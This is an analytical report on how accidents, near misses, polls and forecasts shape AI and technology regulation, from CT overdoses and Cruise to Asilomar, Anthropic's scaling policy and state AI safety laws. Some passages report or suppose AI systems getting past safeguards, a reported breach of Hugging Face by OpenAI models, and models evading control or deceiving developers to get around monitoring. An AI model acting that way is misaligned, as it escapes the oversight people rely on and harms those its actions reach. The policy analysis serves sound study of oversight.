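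More products also reached the market. Applications to the FDA to sell radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to other devices, and nearly all of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned the radiation dose. Some manufacturers added simple features such as a warning when the dose was too high. They also revived an image-construction method that can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but put it aside because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method.

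All this happened without a new statute. A bill to require certified operators had 134 sponsors in Congress but never passed. The FDA found that the manufacturers had broken no rules but suggested improvements, which the industry association added to its standards. Doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans than comparable procedures, but hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners, so manufacturers could make money from the scare by selling safer machines.

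### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, to charge for driverless taxi rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

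California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Officials also complained that the company had not at first shown them the dragging. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

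Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 by April 2025. By February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas and had raised $16 billion from investors.

This sequence does not show how much of Waymo's growth came from the accident. Waymo had been developing driverless cars since 2009 and might have overtaken Cruise anyway. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise's handling of the investigation may also have hurt it as much as the injury did. If so, the case gives companies a stronger reason to be candid with regulators after an accident than to prevent one.

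Broader studies disagree about whether rivals benefit. Galasso and Luo cite Ball and colleagues, who found that medical device recalls reduced innovation at the company responsible and increased it at its rivals. Krieger and colleagues found the opposite for drugs withdrawn from sale. In the CT case, large manufacturers gained whether or not the overdoses involved their machines.

### What decides between the effects

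Much of the difference between these cases depends on whether a safer design exists, who pays for the harm, and whether customers can switch.

| Case | Safer design | Who faced the cost | Alternative for customers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT overdoses | Already invented | Hospitals and doctors | Few for many scans | More safety research |
| Failed implants | None that suppliers controlled | Suppliers of materials | Few other suppliers | Suppliers left |
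| Three Mile Island | Better training and operation | All utilities, through shared insurance | Coal and other power | Industry inspections; fewer new plants |
| Chernobyl | Newer reactors, but slow and expensive to build | Mostly the Soviet state | Fossil fuels | Slower growth |
| Cruise | A rival's cars | Cruise and General Motors | Waymo or an ordinary taxi | Rival grew |

In Galasso and Luo's theory, companies invest more in safer versions of a product and less in risky ones when people become more afraid of it. Total innovation is then likely to rise if scientists know how to make the product much safer, and to fall if it is already about as safe as it can be.

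AI developers can readily add the equivalent of a dose warning, such as software that monitors an agent and stops it when it acts suspiciously. It is much less clear whether they have an equivalent of the shelved imaging method, a known way to build a capable system that is far less dangerous. Gans's proposal to fund neglected AI architectures therefore looks more valuable. A company under pressure after an accident will probably turn to whatever is nearly ready, and a safer design will be nearly ready only if someone has already done the early research.

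Liability can push companies to do more research or to leave a market. Among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, higher liability costs went with more research spending. The polymer suppliers left the implant market because they earned little from implants and could not redesign them. If a court held a datacentre owner fully liable for a customer's AI agent, datacentre owners might respond the same way. Holding the developer liable would be more likely to produce safety research, because the developer can change the agent. Even then, safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect a company from lawsuits, as *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out.

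Customers can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of software. An accident that people blame on one developer should therefore help its rivals, unless people think every model has the same flaw. In that case, the accident hurts all developers and gives them more reason to cooperate, as the nuclear utilities did.

### The cost of overreacting

When people give up a useful technology, they lose its benefits and take on the dangers of whatever replaces it. Makarin and colleagues used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how much air pollution declines in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opens. From this, they estimated that the cleaner air adds about 816,000 years of life per plant. They multiplied this by the 389 missing plants to estimate a worldwide loss of 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

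They warn readers not to take the total literally. Their pollution data start long after Chernobyl, and they could not estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented. Another problem is that the 389 is a count of reactors, while the health benefit is for a whole plant, which often has several. The total is also uncertain because it is unclear how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused.

Even so, a far smaller loss than they estimate could still exceed the harm avoided. Suppose it was a tenth as large, or about 32 million years of life. In 2005, the UN-backed Chernobyl Forum estimated that the accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, and some other estimates run to tens of thousands. If it killed 50,000 people and each lost 40 years, the toll would be 2 million years of life. The unbuilt reactors would have had to cause 16 such accidents to make the slowdown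 worthwhile on health grounds alone.

The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors less safe. Democracies kept old plants running instead of replacing them, and the average age of their reactors rose by nearly four years relative to other countries. Older designs have an estimated 1,000 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 3 to 60 for newer ones. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution after Germany's reactor closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Medical physicists similarly worried that patients too frightened to have a CT scan might miss a diagnosis.

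An excessive reaction can also be hard to undo. When American utilities tried to build reactors again, the expected cost of two in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Changing rules and a lack of recent practice probably both contributed. A country that stopped AI research for a decade might similarly lose the engineers and safety researchers it would need to resume.

A severe reaction to an AI accident may still be justified despite these costs. The worst nuclear accidents so far were recoverable, but a small AI accident might reveal a danger of permanent loss. In the earlier two-period example, a government gives up 6 if it waits when the loss would be recoverable, and 10 if it deploys when the loss would be permanent. If it cannot tell which kind of loss it faces, it should wait only if it puts the chance of permanent loss above 37.5%. Raising the permanent loss from 200 to 2,000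 lowers that threshold to about 3%.

A government can also limit the disruption by restricting only what the accident has shown to be dangerous. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian but left Waymo's in place, so passengers in San Francisco could still take a driverless taxi. That was reasonable because Waymo's cars ran on different software and had not been in a similar accident. Restricting only one developer would be harder to justify after an AI accident if its rivals had trained their models in much the same way.

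## Experiments, polls and forecasts on how people respond to near misses and disasters

How a company or legislature responds to an accident depends partly on how individuals interpret it. This is hard to study from history, because no two accidents happen to the same people in the same circumstances. Psychologists can instead give similar people different accounts of a danger and compare their choices. Much of their work on near misses concerns hurricanes, while studies about AI have mostly relied on focus groups, surveys and forecasts.

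### Why a lucky escape can make people less careful

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University first studied near misses in organisations. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argued that managers tend to count a near miss as a success, because nothing bad happened, and feel safer as a result. They distinguished this felt risk from the statistical risk, which can be calculated and which a lucky outcome doesn't change.

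They then worked with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University to test how people prepare for hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes the first experiment. About 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk imagined that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. Some knew nothing about earlier storms, some learned of a near miss the year before, and the rest learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

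In an experiment described in a press release on Newswise, people who knew of a near miss chose less insurance than those who did not, and some chose none, despite having information suggesting that the risk was high. In a second experiment, people who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters reacted in the same way as the general public, so expertise may not protect AI developers from the same mistake.

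A near miss can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

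Dillon-Merrill (the same researcher as Dillon) later called the two kinds of event resilient and vulnerable near misses in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*. She believes that a near miss changes how much harm people expect from a disaster, not how likely they think it is. Suppose leaving home before a storm costs a household $500, and everyone agrees there is a 10% chance of a direct hit. The table uses invented amounts for the harm each household imagines.

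| What the household remembers | Harm it imagines from a hit | Expected harm | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier storm | $8,000 | $800 | Yes |
| A storm that did no damage | $4,000 | $400 | No |
| A storm that nearly destroyed the house | $12,000 | $1,200 | Yes |

If Dillon-Merrill is right, repeating the 10% figure will not persuade the second household, which already believes it. An official would do better to describe what the last storm could have done to the house.

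Optimism seems to be part of the explanation. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who heard about a near miss that left no obvious damage became more optimistic in general, and that more optimistic people took fewer precautions. People's general willingness to take risks stayed the same whatever they heard about earlier storms.

These experiments mostly used hypothetical scenarios, and the evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon-Merrill cites a study by Dow and Cutter of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm was only a minor factor in their decisions about whether to evacuate.

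A contrary result comes from computer security, which may be closer to AI. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, found that people who had experienced a near miss were more likely to choose the safer response when the options were described as possible gains. People also tend to interpret near misses differently. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that helped to predict how each of them would react to a near miss. These findings suggest that near misses do not always make people complacent.

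### What this predicts for a contained AI incident

Suppose an AI agent under test gets past two of the three safeguards around it, each of which fails 10% of the time, and the third stops it. The developer could truthfully announce that its safeguards contained the agent and that no customer lost data. It could also truthfully announce that only one safeguard, with a one-in-ten chance of failing, kept the agent from reaching the outside world. The hurricane experiments suggest that people would become less careful after the first announcement and more careful after the second.

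Some reassurance might be justified, because here a safeguard worked as intended, whereas people in the experiments escaped by luck. But two other safeguards failed at once. If the three failed independently, an agent would get past any given pair only 1% of the time, so investigators should suspect that the same weakness defeated both. The third safeguard might share that weakness, in which case its real chance of failure was well above 10%. Investigators need to find out how much of the narrow escape was due to good design and how much to luck, which they couldn't learn from either announcement.

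The developer usually gives the first account of an incident, and it has reasons to present it as a disaster avoided. Its staff may sincerely believe this, particularly if they have seen several incidents end harmlessly. Campaigners have the opposite incentive and could make a trivial fault sound like a narrow escape from extinction.

Near misses are especially important for unrecoverable catastrophes because they may be the only direct experience people get with such events. If people draw the wrong lesson from near misses with extinction, no one would survive an actual extinction to correct it.

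### Two versions of a message about AI

The most direct evidence on how an AI incident affects public opinion comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions that the research firm Engagious held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a message to show which parts they like.

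The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to persuade people that AI might cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious reported "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants who heard about the breach no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering, and many were horrified.

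This fits the hurricane research, since a true story can make it much easier to imagine what might have happened. But Engagious also made other changes between the two rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the message more persuasive, as could differences between the two groups of participants or in the news they had seen.

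Engagious did not publish the number of participants or their dial scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the story of the breach, and keep the rest of the script the same. The test would need nearly 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 60%. The researchers would also need to ask the same people again some weeks later, because a reaction during a focus group may not last.

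Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the breach before they attended, although journalists and AI researchers had been discussing it for weeks. This finding does not depend on comparing the rounds. The breach could not have changed these participants' views before they heard of it, so it had not been a focusing event for them in Birkland's sense.

Participants in July also supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The measures in the final version of the message included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and stricter controls on chip exports. People may therefore support a rule for reasons unrelated to an unrecoverable catastrophe, even if the rule would help to prevent one. An incident may still persuade them that the rule is urgent.

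People supported individual measures but still had doubts about government. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

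### Why concrete harms attract more attention

Before the breach, researchers had found that messages about extinction were relatively unpersuasive. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in the United States. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

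Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with more modest results. People were more likely to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

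Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons people do not respond well to warnings of extinction. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not measure any of them, only which messages people preferred.

Another limit is that people chose between messages, so the ranking shows only how persuasive each message was relative to the others. A warning about extinction could come last and still make people more concerned than no message at all. It would have been useful to show some people a single message and others none, and compare how many in each group signed a petition.

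Internet searches are a little closer to behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after prominent scientists and executives publicly warned of it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a few deaths did more to interest people in regulation than the extinction warning did, although many other things influence what people search for.

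People may still come to care about unrecoverable catastrophes. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that audiences found it believable because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and many viewers had lived through the Second World War. A recoverable AI disaster might similarly help people imagine an unrecoverable one. There had been no such disaster by October 2025, but the Engagious sessions offer weak evidence that the Hugging Face breach has since helped some people do this.

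People who are persuaded by recoverable harms may demand protection only from those harms. A law that limits chatbots' conversations with children could be worth passing, but it would do little to stop a company from losing control of an AI system in its own datacentre. Even when a worry is concrete, people may not turn it into a political demand. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

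### What Americans wanted before July 2026

Large majorities of American voters supported AI regulation before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have created that support. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute reported on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It weighted the results to match the population on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. On most questions, respondents had to choose between two policies.

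| Choice | Support for the first option | Support for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

The AI Policy Institute also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Only 16% favoured preemption, in which federal law prevents states from regulating AI.

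Some of these figures depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a datacentre with no AI rules, 57% of people wanted to ban local datacentres. Only 38% did when the alternative was a datacentre subject to safety and other requirements. The wording of the options may also have affected the answers. The mandatory standards option mentioned biological weapons and AI that evades human control, while the no regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which may have raised support for an off switch.

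Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Comparing the wording with the lowest support in June with the wording with the highest support in a later survey would show a rise of 19 points even if nobody had changed their mind. To measure the effect of the summer's incidents, a pollster would have to repeat a June question word for word with a sample recruited and weighted in the same way. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, so a change of less than about six points between two such surveys on an evenly divided question could easily be due to chance.

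Even a carefully repeated poll would not isolate the effect of one incident, because opinion could also have changed between June and the autumn in response to job losses, datacentres or other news. A rise could also be hard to see on questions where support was already close to 90%. Answers about how much people worry have more room to change, since 56% of voters in June were more concerned than excited about AI. The proportion was 41% among those aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those aged 65 and over.

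Supporting a policy in a survey is also much easier than voting for it. Suppose 78% of voters support safety standards but only 2% of them would change their vote over the issue, while 8% oppose standards and 20% of them would. Each side could then shift about 1.6% of the vote, and a politician would have no electoral reason to favour the majority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

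The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people could predict this without intending to vote differently themselves. Exit polls from the November 2026 election are closer to voting behaviour, though they too rely on people's stated reasons. An incident could therefore matter by making existing supporters care more, even if a poll showed no increase in their number.

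### Which events would change forecasters' minds

Polls record what people think now, but pollsters rarely ask what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, has put that question to AI specialists and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting other events. It uses conditional forecasts, in which people estimate the probability of one event assuming another has happened.

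*Conditional Trees* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes the institute's search for early indicators of whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 possible questions. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which the institute used to calculate how informative each answer would be. On average, the questions due to be settled in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This result is encouraging for the method, but eight people are too few to represent forecasters in general.

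One of the four most informative questions was about revenue growth from deep learning, the technique behind current AI. The other three were whether AI would deprive some administration of its power, whether people would shut down an AI system because it sought power, and whether an AI catastrophe would occur and the response would be insufficient.

The last of these is especially relevant because it combines a disaster with people's response to it. A catastrophe followed by an effective response would show that AI was dangerous but that society could still correct its mistakes. If the response were inadequate, people would have reason both to fear the technology and to doubt their ability to control it. A shutdown would be similarly ambiguous, because it would show that a system had sought power but also that its operators had noticed and been able to stop it.

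The institute's other study brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. During April and May 2023, they discussed why they disagreed and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the work as exploring the limits of such collaboration.

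One strong crux was whether METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities before 2030. A test could reveal these without anyone being harmed. But the participants did not expect any single answer to settle the argument. They expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20.

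That small average could conceal a large reaction to an unlikely event. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it does not)

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and would raise it to 5% if a certain incident occurred, but thinks there is only a 1% chance of the incident. The estimate if the incident does not occur must then be about 0.07%. On average, the sceptic expects to change the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points, even though the incident would raise it more than fortyfold. An average change of one point therefore does not prove that the sceptics would ignore a serious warning.

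People who make conditional forecasts are also predicting their own reactions, and they may not react as they predicted. After an incident, a sceptic might decide it was less serious than the one in the question, while a concerned expert might attribute a decade without incidents to luck. Writing down the forecast with precise conditions makes such reinterpretation easier to notice.

The two groups disagreed less about the very long term. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. In the institute's study, the median forecasts for severe harm over that period were 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group. Severe harm included extinction, as well as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, from which people might recover. Much of the dispute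 is therefore about how soon AI could become so dangerous and whether the damage would be permanent, so an incident that shows only that AI can do harm would not settle either question.

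## What the prospect of an irreversible catastrophe changed before July 2026

Companies and legislatures have to decide what to do about the risk of extinction while forecasters still disagree about it. No AI system had caused a catastrophe by July 2026, so any steps companies and legislatures had taken to prevent one were based mostly on expectation. Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s and stopped work before anyone got hurt.

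### A pause without an accident

In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, where a teacher, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. He contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and Mertz gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

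By 1973, researchers could combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible changes to the environment. In July 1974, he and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that all of them observed the moratorium.

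About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), set out four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The scientists also put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

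It also recommended using bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, issued rules that included a grade of strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million should survive an escape. Nobody could have recalled an ordinary strain once it had spread, but a weakened one would die out by itself. By weakening the bacteria, the biologists made a possibly irreversible accident recoverable, which made ending the pause much easier.

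Such self-restraint is rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development. It suggests that people are more likely to attempt self-governance when the risk is salient, the field is small, gatekeepers support it and the government might otherwise step in. Recombinant DNA research fitted this description well. The NIH paid for most of it and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The biologists also feared that a public debate would bring what Berg called "crippling restrictions" (quoted in *Trust in Science*), so they were trying to prevent legislation as well as an epidemic. The pause was also a small sacrifice, because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months.

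Berg doubted that the same approach would work where people had a strong economic interest in the outcome. Yi's history suggests that economic interests were already weakening the approach. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

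The fears also seem to have been mistaken. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. James Watson, who had helped draft the call for a moratorium, later dismissed it as "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. But the mistake was easy to correct because the NIH could relax its rules without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH did so as scientists came to understand the risks better.

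### From a call to pause to a promise to pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

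Few of the conditions that had helped the biologists applied to AI developers. They relied on investors and customers, so no single funder could make them comply, and a company that paused could expect to lose business to one that did not. They also had no safeguard like the biologists' weakened bacteria that would have let them resume work safely.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no specific demands, so they could sign it and keep competing.

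Anthropic made a more specific promise that September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used if-then commitments, in which a company states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If it could not put them in place, it would pause. A test result would thus prompt the precautions that a disaster prompts elsewhere, while there was still time to act.

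OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI count 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

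The commitments had some effect on the direction of development. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced the next level of safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026 that makes this claim, he also says he is unsure the result was worth all the effort. This is an insider's judgment, but the company did make a demanding change without waiting for an attack.

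### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The safeguards for more capable models would have been far harder to achieve. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, and the research institute RAND considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause.

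Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might achieve nothing. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from four points to three. If the other three take over its work and are equally careful, the total stays at four. If they take over the work of a more careful company that had added only half a point, the total rises from 3.5 to 4. Anthropic's reasoning is closest to this last case. Outsiders have trouble checking that reasoning, and every developer has an incentive to believe it is the careful one.

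Another reason was that the tests did not give clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. But slower and more realistic studies did not establish that it was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an ambiguous result was unlikely to do so.

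Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgment. Anthropic's staff had a strong incentive not to find danger if finding it would force the company to stop work. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. This is a general problem with if-then commitments when a company runs the tests that could restrict its own work.

Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first. They argue that a real pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model will not get the same reaction. Karnofsky expected a pause to look like crying wolf unless the company could make a compelling case that the risk was high. He also thought some rivals close behind would see it as an opportunity. These are all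 guesses, since no frontier developer had tried such a pause.

They came to see the change more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Anthropic had also already weakened the promise. The 2023 version let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

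Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of non-binding safety goals and a report, published every three to six months, on the risks of its models. It kept all of its existing safeguards. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

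The remaining safeguards were mostly aimed at attackers with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons, a threat Karnofsky does not place in the highest-stakes category. Protection against model theft by the most capable states became a recommendation for the whole industry, although such theft could permanently end a developer's control of its model. The policy was therefore weakest against some of the dangers that would be hardest to reverse.

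### Laws passed before a disaster

California came close to passing a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Meta and others opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, although he agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

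Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. The law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Tam summarises. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

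Illinois was third. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on Monday, 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, describing it as a way to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The law's main new requirement is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

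The European Union went further in some respects. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Threshold for harm |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage |
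| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; starts in 2027 | At first 100 or more people, or $1 billion; then amended to follow California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; starts in 2027 | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines from August 2026 | No count; large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society |

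### Why the thresholds miss irreversibility

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds, so its wording is a good guide to all three. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, printed before final passage, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

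The definition can include a recoverable disaster and leave out an irreversible one. The WannaCry ransomware cost the world around $8 billion. If a frontier model had launched a similar attack on its own and destroyed that much property, the damage would have been eight times the definition's threshold, even though the victims recovered. Human extinction would exceed the threshold too, but gradual disempowerment might never meet it, because it need not involve a single incident or any violent death.

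The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. Under the Illinois bill, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". By the time anyone is injured, the thieves may have made copies that nobody can recall. A loss of control also counts only if it injures someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt.

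The duties in Illinois's law do not become stricter as the potential harm grows. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 60 people means 0.06 expected deaths, and the same chance of killing all eight billion people means eight million, but the law requires the same kind of framework and audit for both. The threshold can be defended as a minimum meant to cover every larger disaster too. That is reasonable for deciding which risks a company has to plan for, and a single number is easier to apply than a judgment about whether society could recover.

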